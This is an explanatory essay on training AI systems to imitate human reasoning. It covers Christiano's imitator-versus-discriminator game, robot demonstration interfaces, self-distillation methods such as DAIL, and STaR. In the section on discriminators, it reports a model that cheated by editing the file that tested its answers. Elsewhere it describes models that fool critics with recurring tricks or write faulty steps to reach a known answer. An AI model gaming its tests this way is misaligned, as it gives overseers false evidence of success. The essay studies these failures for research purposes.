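Playing the full game for every decision would take too much human time, so Hugh, like the person in the Go proposal, would step in only occasionally, at random or when another AI flags a possible mistake. When he does, the system pauses before Arthur's action takes effect. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's choice, and he can question Eva about how it will judge. He then writes an action that he would want Arthur to take and that Eva is likely to mistake for Arthur's. Eva sees both actions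 and guesses which one is Arthur's. If the guess is right, Eva gets 1 point and Arthur gets −1, and the scores are reversed if it is wrong. Arthur gets no warning of these comparisons, so it should always choose as if one were about to happen.

If Arthur makes a million decisions and Hugh steps in on one in 10,000, for half an hour each time, Hugh spends 50 hours in total. That's manageable, but it gives Arthur only 100 examples, so Arthur would already have to be a very good learner.

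### A result weaker than either player

Christiano accepted that the intersection might be much weaker than Hugh or Arthur. His main answer was to give Hugh AI assistants. In the video game, a human could control an AI character with instructions such as "move to point X", and an AI would choose the exact path, so the path wouldn't look human. A program could also search for a path that is close to the human's but fools Eva.

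Assistants also allow *bootstrapping*. Once Arthur has learned a task, Hugh can use Arthur's help to demonstrate a harder one, and the next version of Arthur learns from the two of them together. Christiano thought this could raise performance far beyond human ability, but he called it a big open question and was less sure of it than of the similar process for AIs that act on human approval.

If an assistant writes most of a justification, the learner is no longer copying a human's reasons. Hugh can cause a similar problem by himself. In the table above, he might recognise at a glance that a group is dead and then write out a list of replies because Arthur can copy a list. Hugh's judgements would be right 95% of the time, but Arthur would have to rely on the lists alone, and they would sometimes fail to support the judgements.

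The safety argument for accepting a weaker result is that Hugh does all the planning and Arthur only tries to pass for him. Hugh is also very unlikely to do something catastrophic, so causing a catastrophe that Eva can recognise would let her tell Arthur from Hugh. The argument doesn't cover catastrophes she can't recognise, or accidents in situations where Arthur imitates badly.

### People who adapt to a robot

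Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) tested Hugh's part of the scheme with robots in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*. They started with a robot controller trained on one skilled person's demonstrations and asked other people to add a few more. People do the same task in different ways. For example, to pick up a nut, some people reach across and then down, while others reach down and then across. Adding a second style often made the robot perform worse.

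Their interface therefore told people while they worked whether each action fitted what the robot had already learned. For an action $a$ in situation $s$, the score was

$$M = \begin{cases} 1 - \min\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s) - a)^2}{\lambda},\, 1\right) & \text{if the situation is familiar} \\ 1 & \text{if it is new} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(s)$ is the action the existing controller would take and $\lambda$ sets how much difference is acceptable. A situation counted as familiar if five separately trained networks roughly agreed on what to do. People could therefore do as they liked where the robot was unsure, but had to follow its habits where it was confident. The interface showed green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If too many were incompatible, it rejected the demonstration and replayed the worst parts next to examples from the original person.

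The table shows how often the robot succeeded after training.

| Task | People | Original demonstrations only | Additions without guidance | The same additions, filtered afterwards | Additions with live guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg (simulated) | 16 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 4 | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg onto a plate (real robot) | 4 | 60% | 30% | – | 85% |

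Removing bad actions afterwards barely helped, while guiding people as they worked raised success on all three tasks. The egg result is the most striking but also the least reliable. In that task and the hammer task, everyone worked without guidance first, so practice may explain some of the difference. In the nut task, people were randomly assigned to work with or without guidance, and the gain was smaller, at 6 points.

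In this experiment, people adapted to the first demonstrator's habits rather than to the robot's limits. Similar adaptation could help when several people write justifications in conflicting styles. But as Gandhi and colleagues point out, if the first person pours the cereal before the milk, the interface will push everyone else to do the same.

*ARMADA* (Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues, 2024) studied how people adapt their movements to a robot. Fifteen people wore a headset and did three tasks with their bare hands, such as pulling a tissue from a box. The researchers then replayed each person's movements on a real robot. The replay succeeded 1.3% of the time when people moved naturally, and 71.1% of the time when the headset showed them a virtual robot following their hands.

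With the virtual robot hidden again, the average was about 33%. People had apparently learned something about the robot's limits, but part of the gain over natural movement may come from the instructions, because the researchers hadn't asked people in the natural condition to move in a way that a robot could follow.

Similar tools are now fairly common in robotics. *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a phone on a handheld gripper. The phone checks sixty times a second whether the robot's arm could reach the same position without moving too fast or hitting itself. If it couldn't, the phone vibrates and shows the arm in red. This feedback let the robot replay more of the recordings, especially for tossing objects. *RUMI* (November 2026) also shows the robot's pose live during a demonstration.

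All these tools take the robot's limits from a model of its body. Nobody has an equivalent model of which reasons a language model could learn to give, so Eva would have to discover the limits for justifications during training.

An AI can also take Hugh's role. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains a teacher AI that knows things its student doesn't, such as the exact distance to each obstacle, while the student has only camera images. The training lowers the teacher's reward when its actions differ from those the student would take, so the teacher learns to do the task in ways the student can copy. Christiano wanted Hugh to make the same trade-off.

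### Language models against an evaluator

Other researchers have tested Arthur and Eva's side of the game. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a language model to write answers that a critic would mistake for an expert's. The critic reads two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the model, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. The model's reward is

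$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the critic picks the model's answer} \\ \tau & \text{if it declares a tie} \\ 0 & \text{if it picks the expert's answer} \end{cases}$$

with $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Without ties, a critic facing a perfect imitation could only guess, and its random verdicts would disrupt the training. The same language model plays both roles and reasons in writing before it answers or judges.

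They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers and, where possible, with reinforcement learning that used a program to check the answers. The first two rows of the table give accuracy, and the last gives how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning on expert answers | Training against the critic | Training with an answer checker |
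|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics (7 billion) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry (7 billion) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

These are large gains over direct copying, and they came from the same expert answers. But the critic never compared the model's reasoning with an expert's, because it saw only the answers. The model found its own way to reach them, and on the number puzzles it learned to try combinations and go back when they failed. (GPT-5 had written the expert solutions to those puzzles.)

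The experiments also confirm Christiano's warning about going in circles. When the critic trained only on the model's latest answers, the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic. Keeping old answers in the critic's training data raised the smallest model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.4% to 41.3%.

An evaluator can still reward the wrong things. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 22,000 human-written corrections to faulty programs. When its only reward came from a discriminator, the model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its programs were no more likely to work. Christiano's argument requires Eva to tell success from failure, and the discriminator apparently couldn't. Setting the reward to zero for programs that failed their tests, and to the discriminator's score for the rest,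 raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

Cai and colleagues' critic did better at this, perhaps because it reasoned before judging. Without that reasoning, the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as with fine-tuning. So Christiano's assumption about Eva may be reasonable for a strong evaluator, at least on problems where it can work out which answer is right.

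Damani and colleagues also found some support for his hope that an evaluator would catch inhuman behaviour. In one task, a model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answers. After imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning, it cheated more than 96% of the time. Adding the discriminator reduced this to 1%, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained the same cheat. Another model had written the demonstrations, so the discriminator was checking whether behaviour resembled that of a mostly well-behaved AI, rather than a human.

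Style caused more trouble in their story-writing experiment. A discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone made training more stable. For justifications, this would mean having Eva compare the claims and ignore the wording, which should also make it easier for Hugh to pass.

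Hugh can only adapt if he understands what Eva is responding to. Christiano suggested letting him learn by trial and error from detailed feedback, making Eva's model transparent, or training Eva to explain its guesses. Explanations may not be enough. Cai and colleagues trained a critic that wrote detailed explanations, but they found it hard to extract a stable set of criteria from them, and the critic could prefer very different answers at different points in training.

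A simpler evaluator is easier to interpret. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) used an evaluator whose only inputs were eight features of each response, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. When a model was trained against a fixed version of this evaluator, its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The cause was visible in the evaluator's weights, which counted longer responses as more expert-like.

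This is the same problem as the star in the video game. Hugh would respond by writing shorter responses, so that length stopped looking like a sign of the expert. Wiliński and colleagues instead updated the evaluator, which kept responses at about 648 tokens. Another model preferred these responses to the original model's 85.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% when the evaluator was fixed. Leaving length out of the features worked almost as well, at about 84% with or without updates. However, eight readable features are probably too few to judge whether a justification is sound, and the demonstrations again came from a language model.

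No published experiment appears to have run the full three-party game. In the language-model studies, the model and the evaluator adapted, but the expert answers stayed fixed. In the robot studies, people adapted to fixed rules or an existing controller, not to an evaluator that was learning to tell them from the robot. *X-Diffusion* (2025) trains a classifier to tell human movements from a robot's, but it adds noise to the human recordings until the classifier can't tell the two apart, so the person doesn't have to change how they move.

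None of these evaluators read a human's reasons for a decision either. Testing that with current methods would take a lot of human time. At ten minutes each, 22,000 justifications would take about 3,700 hours to write, and Hugh might have to write new ones whenever Eva found another difference. Christiano thought only weak learners would need repeated rounds, since a strong one could anticipate how the game would go. He also pointed out that researchers already meet their systems halfway, though they don't call it that, by choosing tasks and methods those systems can imitate.

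## Having the AI rewrite and expand the human's solution

Writing justifications that an AI can copy takes people a lot of time, and experts' time is expensive. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) estimates that one expert solution to a very hard problem can cost more than $1,000. A cheaper approach is to let people write as they normally would and have the AI adapt their solutions. The developer shows the AI a problem and its human solution, has it write out the full reasoning in its own words, and then trains it to produce that reasoning from the problem alone.

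With $x$ for the problem, $s$ for the human solution and $r$ for the rewritten one, the simplest version is

$$r \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, s), \qquad \text{then minimise} \quad -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the learner before training. Given the human's solution, it acts as an *informed copy* of the learner, with the same parameters but more context. Following a solution is usually easier than finding one, so the informed copy may be able to explain a solution that the learner could not have found. Its explanation should also be close to in-distribution, because the learner's own parameters produced it.

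### Filling in the steps that people leave out

*Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied a variant of this to a forum where people discuss competition mathematics. One problem there was to find all whole numbers $x$ and $y$ with $2^{2^x} + 1 = 17y$. A user answered that the remainders of powers of 2 when divided by 17 repeat every eight steps, so $2^{2^x}$ leaves remainder 1 whenever $x \ge 3$. The user concluded that $x$ is at most 2 and that the only solution is $x = 2$, $y = 1$.

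This answer contains two didactic shortcuts. It leaves the reader to notice that a remainder of 1 would make the left side leave remainder 2, which is impossible for a multiple of 17, and then to try the remaining values of $x$. The rewritten version derives the contradiction and works out that $x = 0$, 1 and 2 give 3, 5 and 17, of which only the last is a multiple of 17.

Qwen 2.5 72B, which is much larger than the models being trained, rewrote about 650,000 forum solutions in this way. Fine-tuning on the original, concise solutions lowered scores on standard tests. Fine-tuning on the rewritten ones raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score from 47.1% to 58.8% on the MATH test and from 14.5% to 24.3% on OlympiadBench.

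Some of this gain could have come from the large model's ability rather than from the forum users' solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a rewriter of only 1.5 billion parameters. The learner reached 61.0% on MATH and 22.7% on OlympiadBench, about the same as before, while the small rewriter scored 55.0% and 21.3%. The learner outperformed the model that had written its training text, so the human solutions probably contributed something. Training on the small model's own solutions to the same problems would be a stricter test.

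In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had already used the model being trained to rewrite the reference answers. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat each task with its reference answer and asked it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide. On mathematics problems, they compared the final answers in the two versions and trained on the original text if they differed.

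On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the model scored 29.4% before training, 31.9% after training on the original solutions and 34.4% after training on its own rewrites of them. The difference was much larger on general requests. GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to an older model's on 66% of these requests before training, 23% after training on the original mathematics solutions and 67% after training on the rewrites. Training on human text apparently changed how the model wrote about other subjects, and rewriting the text first mostly prevented this.

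Using the human's original solution when the rewrite fails is sensible, but the learner then still copies human text word for word on the problems it couldn't follow, which are likely to be the hardest.

### Expanding solutions to problems the learner cannot solve

Mendes, Park and Ritter built their method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), for these hard problems. They tell the informed copy that it is an expert mathematician and give it the human solution as a hint. They instruct it to reason as if solving the problem for the first time, without mentioning the solution, taking any intermediate result as given or jumping to the answer. They also tell it not to worry about length. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the expansions averaged about four times the length of the originals. In one geometry problem, the expert relied on an angle being acute without saying why, and the expansion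 included the proof.

This prompt was enough for Qwen2.5, but not for Qwen3 in thinking mode, in which the model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Qwen3 kept referring to the reference solution despite the instructions. It also corrected itself less often than usual, since it had a correct solution to follow. Mendes and colleagues therefore had the learner and the informed copy write each trace together, which they call a mixed rollout:

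1. The learner, which sees only the problem and the text so far, proposes the next token.
2. The informed copy calculates the probability it would give that token.
3. If this probability is at least 0.8, the token stays. Otherwise, the informed copy chooses the token.

The purpose was to keep the learner's natural way of reasoning and use the informed copy only to keep it consistent with the expert's solution. Taken literally, though, the rule gives the learner very little influence. Two tokens can't both have a probability of 0.8, so a proposed token is kept only if it is already by far the informed copy's most likely token. If the learner gives that token a probability of 0.5 and the informed copy gives it 0.9, it enters the trace with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The learner can make the informed copy's most likely token even more likely, but it can't add a token that the informed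 copy wouldn't have written.

Mixed rollouts improved the results for Qwen3-8B, but for Qwen2.5 they were slightly worse than having the informed copy write alone. The traces for Qwen3 stopped after 256 tokens because complete ones can run to tens of thousands, so Qwen3 learned only from the start of each expansion, which sets out the approach.

### Steps that only work if you know the answer

Expansion removes one defect but can introduce another, the *rationalisation shortcut*. An informed copy knows the solution's conclusion, so it may write a faulty step to reach it. In an example from Mendes and colleagues, the model derived a result with an irrational part, then ignored that part because the known answer was a whole number. To illustrate with invented numbers, the model might derive $45 + \sqrt{7}$ and continue, "so the answer is 45."

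Plain imitation raises the probability of this step along with all the others. DAIL instead uses a *contrastive* loss, which compares the learner with two informed copies at every position of the expansion:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sol}}\big) \; - \; \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{way}}\big) \Big]$$

All three distributions are for the next token, given the problem and the expansion up to that point. The first term is small when the learner's probabilities match those of $\pi_{\text{sol}}$, the copy that has access to the whole human solution. The second term rewards the learner for differing from $\pi_{\text{way}}$, the *negative reference*. This copy has only a list of waypoints, which a simple program extracts from the human solution. For calculation problems, the waypoints are the final answer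 and the other numbers in the solution. For proofs, they include short expressions such as $2k - 1$. Because the negative reference has these results but not the reasoning that connects them, it tends to jump from one to the next.

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term. For $\gamma$ below 1, the distribution that minimises the loss at a single position is

$$\pi_\theta \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{sol}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{sol}}}{\pi_{\text{way}}}\right)^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$$

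Suppose there are only two ways to continue, explaining the next result or jumping to it. The copy with the full solution jumps with probability 0.4, and the negative reference jumps with probability 0.8. Mendes and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.1$, which makes the exponent 1/9 and the learner's best probability of jumping about 0.35. With $\gamma = 0.5$, that probability would be 0.1. The correction they used is therefore mild at each token, though it can add up over a long expansion.

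### What DAIL improved

Mendes and colleagues trained on two small sets of human solutions. One has 417 past AIME problems, chosen because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve them in 32 attempts. Members of an online community wrote the solutions. The other has 669 olympiad problems with proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. A program can't mark these proofs, so reinforcement learning that relies on checking a final answer can't use them.

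The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the 417 AIME problems. The last two columns are for reinforcement learning on the same problems and on a standard set of more than 40,000.

| Test | Measure | Before training | DAIL | Reinforcement, same problems | Reinforcement, 40,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | pass@1 | 6.8% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
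| | pass@128 | 33.5% | 37.8% | 32.8% | 27.8% |
| BeyondAIME (100 problems) | pass@1 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| | pass@128 | 41.0% | 46.0% | 40.0% | 27.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | pass@1 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| | pass@128 | 51.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 41.7% |

With 128 attempts per problem, the model trained with DAIL solved more problems on all three tests, including seven more of the 60 recent AIME problems. According to the abstract, the largest gain in pass@128 across the Qwen models was 31%. But accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed, and it fell slightly on two of the tests. Solving more problems over many attempts is useful when there is another way to pick out the correct attempt.

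Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions made the model worse, and so did STaR, which fine-tunes the model on explanations it wrote after seeing only the final answer. Mendes and colleagues conclude that hard problems need both an expert's guidance and text in the model's own style. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because both alternatives used plain imitation while DAIL used the contrastive loss.

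The loss matters a great deal. Plain imitation gave the best scores on the 417 training problems, whether the model had copied the human solutions or the expansions, but it did worse than DAIL on new problems. Mendes and colleagues take this as evidence that plain imitation teaches shortcuts. The models could also have memorised the answers, which would be fairly easy after five passes through 417 problems.

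A comparison on BeyondAIME measures the effect of each part of the loss. Pass@128 was 41% before training, 44% when the learner only matched the fully informed copy, and 46% with the negative reference added. Each percentage point is one problem, so matching the informed copy's whole distribution, instead of the particular tokens it wrote, accounts for three of the five problems gained, and the negative reference accounts for the other two. Training the learner to imitate the negative reference lowered the result to about 38%, as the theory predicts.

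Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the olympiad proofs, then tested them by stopping their reasoning after 512 to 4,096 tokens and asking for an answer. With half as many tokens, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones. They may have learned to start on a promising approach sooner, which would fit with their training on 256-token openings. These limits are short for models that can write tens of thousands of tokens, and the training might help less when there is no limit.

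DAIL also performed roughly as well as training on the same amount of text per example from a much stronger model, Qwen3-235B. At 512 tokens, DAIL's pass@128 was 18%, compared with 15% for training on the larger model's text. At 4,096 tokens, DAIL reached 49%, compared with 55% for the larger model's text.

### Other subjects

The effect outside mathematics was mixed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, training on mathematics changed single-attempt accuracy by at most one percentage point. Pass@128 rose by 1.4 to 3.1 points for Qwen3 and fell from 85.9% to 84.3% for Qwen2.5. Because the questions are multiple-choice, a model guessing at random would almost certainly pick each right answer at least once in 128 tries, so the GPQA results mainly show that the training did little harm.

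Training directly on other subjects gave uneven results too. On small maze puzzles, where the solution was the path through the maze, DAIL raised single-attempt accuracy from 13.5% to 20.6%, but reinforcement learning reached 43.5%. With 128 attempts, DAIL solved every maze, while reinforcement learning solved 48%. On hard health questions, the overall score stayed at 0.16. The responses took more account of the person's situation but followed instructions less well.

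### Correcting the learner's own attempts

In DAIL and the method from 2024, the learner trains on text written with the solution in view. When it works alone, it has to continue from its own text, which may contain kinds of errors that no expansion had. ALVINN had the same problem. Three methods from January 2026 avoid it by having the learner write its own attempt first. The informed copy then reads the attempt and gives its probabilities for each next token, without writing any text. This training is *on-policy* because the current learner writes the text.

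Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, show the informed copy a worked solution. If $\hat r$ is the learner's attempt, their basic loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat r \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|\hat r|} \sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, s, \hat r_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat r_{<t})\big) \right]$$

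If the learner makes a mistake early, the informed copy's probabilities show how a model given the solution would continue from that mistake. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B's average on three mathematics competitions rose from 37.1% to 42.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 61.8% to 63.4%, and the 4-billion-parameter model's barely changed. Fine-tuning directly on the same solutions lowered all three models' averages. A stronger language model wrote those solutions, so these results are not evidence about human reasons.

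*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require a human solution. The informed copy reads feedback on an attempt, such as an error message, or a successful attempt by the same model. In one example, a user asks for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, the model writes one, and the user replies, "Don't include n." After reading this reply, the informed copy gives much lower probabilities to the few tokens that caused the mistake and leaves the others almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have marked the whole answer as wrong. On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with this method, compared with 41.2% with reinforcement learning.

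The third method, from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), is meant to teach new skills without erasing old ones. The informed copy reads an expert's demonstration for the same request. On a test of using software tools, the model chose the right call 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with the demonstration. The perfect score alone doesn't show much understanding, because the demonstration contains the right call. But the researchers also read 50 of the informed copy's reasoning traces and found them all valid. The informed copy's predictions were also closer to the original model's than were those of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, with about half the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

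| Method | What the informed copy reads | Who writes the training text | What the learner matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Pang and colleagues | Reference answer | Informed copy | The exact tokens |
| Mendes and colleagues | Expert solution | Informed copy, or both together | The informed copy's probabilities, and away from the negative reference's |
| Zhao and colleagues | Worked solution | Learner | The informed copy's probabilities |
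| Hübotter and colleagues | Feedback or a successful attempt | Learner | The informed copy's probabilities |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Expert demonstration | Learner | The informed copy's probabilities |

Mendes and colleagues also tried an on-policy version of DAIL, but the loss fell extremely slowly. They suspect their problems were too hard. If the learner's attempt makes no progress, the informed copy may have nothing useful to correct.

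### How much the solution itself contributes

Later studies question whether on-policy methods teach the content of the solution. Zhao and colleagues had the learner write its attempts with Qwen3's thinking mode off, while the informed copy had it on, so the two differed in how they reasoned as well as in what they had read. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, repeated this on three sizes of Qwen3, with and without the solution. Average accuracy with thinking on was 53.5% before training, 56.2% after training with the solution and 55.4% after training without it, so most of the gain came from the difference in modes. When both had thinking on, accuracy fell to 50.7%.

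In another test, they kept the modes the same and changed only what the informed copy read. Across five models, with attempts of up to 256 tokens, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points with the right solution, fell by 0.7 with a solution to a different problem and fell by 3.7 with the answer alone. The right solution's advantage over an unrelated one disappeared with attempts of up to 1,024 tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, consistently wrong answers worked at least as well as correct ones, raising accuracy from 34.0% to 42.2%, while correct answers raised it to 39.9%.

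*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review from 2026, also finds that the same information can help ordinary instruction-following models and harm thinking ones. It ranks a worked solution as risky to show the informed copy, because the learner may memorise it.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that the best-known version of the method works by pushing the learner away from the informed copy. Zhao and colleagues had found that stylistic words, such as reasoning connectives, dominated the loss, so they capped how much each possible token can contribute to it. A contribution above the cap is constant, so it no longer affects the learner's training. The tokens this affects are the ones the informed copy favours.

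Suppose the learner gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the informed copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Without the cap, training moves the first probability up towards 0.9. With it, He and colleagues proved that the learner moves as if its target were

$$\text{first token: } 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54, \qquad \text{second token: } 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$$

The learner becomes less likely to produce the token that the informed copy favors. The informed copy is given the solution and needs to explore less, so moving away from it makes the learner's reasoning longer. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.3% to 49.6% under the capped loss, and its responses more than doubled in length. Matching the informed copy without a cap made the responses shorter and the answers worse.

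He and colleagues then trained models to move away from the informed copy. Qwen3-8B peaked at 73.3% when the informed copy had read the right solutions and reached 71.5% when it had read solutions to other problems. But Zhao and colleagues measured 75.8% for the same model with thinking switched on and no further training. The training seems mostly to have restored a way of reasoning that Qwen3 already had.

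These results only partly carry over to DAIL. Its loss also pushes the learner away from a copy given too much information, and this push has almost the same mathematical form and strength as the one He and colleagues used. Some of Qwen2.5's gain could therefore come from this push rather than from the experts. Longer reasoning can't explain Qwen3's gains, though, because they held under equal token limits. Running DAIL with solutions to the wrong problems would show how much the experts contributed.

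### When the learner cannot follow the solution

An informed copy can only expand a solution it understands. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained nothing from DAIL: it solved 24% of the BeyondAIME problems within 128 attempts both before and after training, and its single-attempt accuracy fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. Mendes and colleagues think the training problems were too hard for it. Another Llama model, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, improved from 45% to 57% with 4,096 tokens, so the model family was not the obstacle.

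On-policy methods have the same limit. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion parameters, which couldn't make enough use of the demonstrations. Their method beat fine-tuning by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. Hübotter and colleagues also found that gains grew with model size.

However, the learner doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. Qwen2.5 had failed each of the 417 AIME problems 32 times and could still learn from expansions of their solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model could rewrite forum answers well enough to help a larger one. Learning depends on how far the human's text is from something the model can follow, so a fuller solution from the human might help a weak learner more than a better method of expansion.

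No expansion can supply facts that the learner has no access to, such as how pale the doctor's patient looked.

These failures are hard to detect because the informed copy has the conclusion even when its reasoning is wrong. Checking the final answer, as Yang, Pang and colleagues did, catches only some of them, since a model can make a faulty argument and then copy the answer from the reference. A proof has no final answer to check. In Go, a model given "Black cuts, so the corner dies" can write out eight moves that end in a capture, even if White would never play that way. If the moves are wrong, training on them teaches the model errors that the original comment didn't contain.

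## Keeping the human's decision and searching for reasons that lead to it

An informed copy needs a written solution to expand, but most records of human decisions, including the Go games that Silver and colleagues used, contain no reasons. With these records, a developer can keep the human's decision, have the learner propose reasons for it, and train the learner on the reasons that make the decision easier to reach.

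### Reasons as a latent variable

In statistics, a latent variable is something that shapes the data without appearing in it. Here the latent variable is the justification $z$. As before, the learner makes the human's decision $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

and training tries to raise the logarithm of this quantity, called the marginal likelihood.

Nobody can compute the sum directly, because it covers every text the learner could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible justifications of 100 tokens. Sampling can estimate the sum, but the estimate is poor on the positions where the learner has the most to learn. If one in a million of its justifications leads to the human's move, a thousand samples will almost certainly contain none that do.

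Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, derive what the ideal training data would be. When the justification fully determines the decision, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta} = \sum_z p(z \mid x, y)\, \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}, \qquad p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

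So the learner should imitate justifications in proportion to $p(z \mid x, y)$, their probability given the decision. Suppose the learner writes one reason 6% of the time and another 2%, both always lead to the human's move, and no other reason does. Then three quarters of the targets should be the first reason and one quarter the second.

The denominator of $p(z \mid x, y)$ is the same impossible sum, so practical methods approximate it. Most use expectation–maximisation, which alternates between finding reasons with the current learner and training the learner on those reasons. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) applies this procedure to mathematics problems without the reference solutions that many of the datasets include. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model to sample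 from $p(z \mid x, y)$.

Phan and colleagues keep one justification per question in memory and replace it whenever the learner writes a new one that gives the right answer. Their method outperformed fine-tuning on human-written rationales, but it is slow on hard questions. A replacement takes $1/p(y \mid x)$ attempts on average, or 100 when the learner succeeds 1% of the time.

### STaR

The best-known early version is the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples of reasoning.

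1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. Where the answer is wrong, the model sees the right one as a hint and writes a rationale for it. The researchers call this step *rationalisation*.
3. They discard every rationale that doesn't end in the right answer.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the rest, with the hints removed, and repeat the process with the new model.

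Without the second step, the model would learn nothing from questions it always gets wrong. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Trained on answers alone | STaR without rationalisation | STaR with rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

Rationalisation made little difference on GSM8K, probably because it supplied usable rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA.

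STaR accepts any reasoning that ends in the right answer, even when the reasoning is wrong. It accepts nonsense followed by a random guess one time in five on a question with five options, and half the time on a yes-or-no question. Zelikman and colleagues found that some accepted rationales merely asserted that the right option had whatever property the question asked for. When they sampled more varied rationales, the models got worse, because more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning. A lucky guess is less likely among the 361 points of a Go board, but a model can still give a bad reason for a natural-looking move.

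Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowd workers to rank rationales for the same questions. The workers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to human-written ones. The human rationales were easy to beat because they came from CoS-E, where about nine in ten explanations add no background knowledge. The researchers took the result as a sign of how hard it is to get good rationales from people.

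### Scoring reasons by how much they help

*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaced STaR's pass-or-fail check with the usefulness gain. Its demonstrators are mostly programs that calculate near-perfect play in card and dice games but can't explain it. Good play in these games involves bluffing, so a program's decision in each situation is a set of probabilities, such as usually folding and occasionally calling.

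The learner is Qwen3-8B. Each round of training has four steps:

1. *Propose backwards.* The learner sees the situation and a rough description of the expert's decision, such as "Fold often; call sometimes; raise never." It writes eight explanations of why this is the best strategy.
2. *Score forwards.* The researchers measure how probable the expert's decision becomes when the learner has each explanation in front of it. They compare this with an average over four explanations that the learner wrote without seeing the decision.
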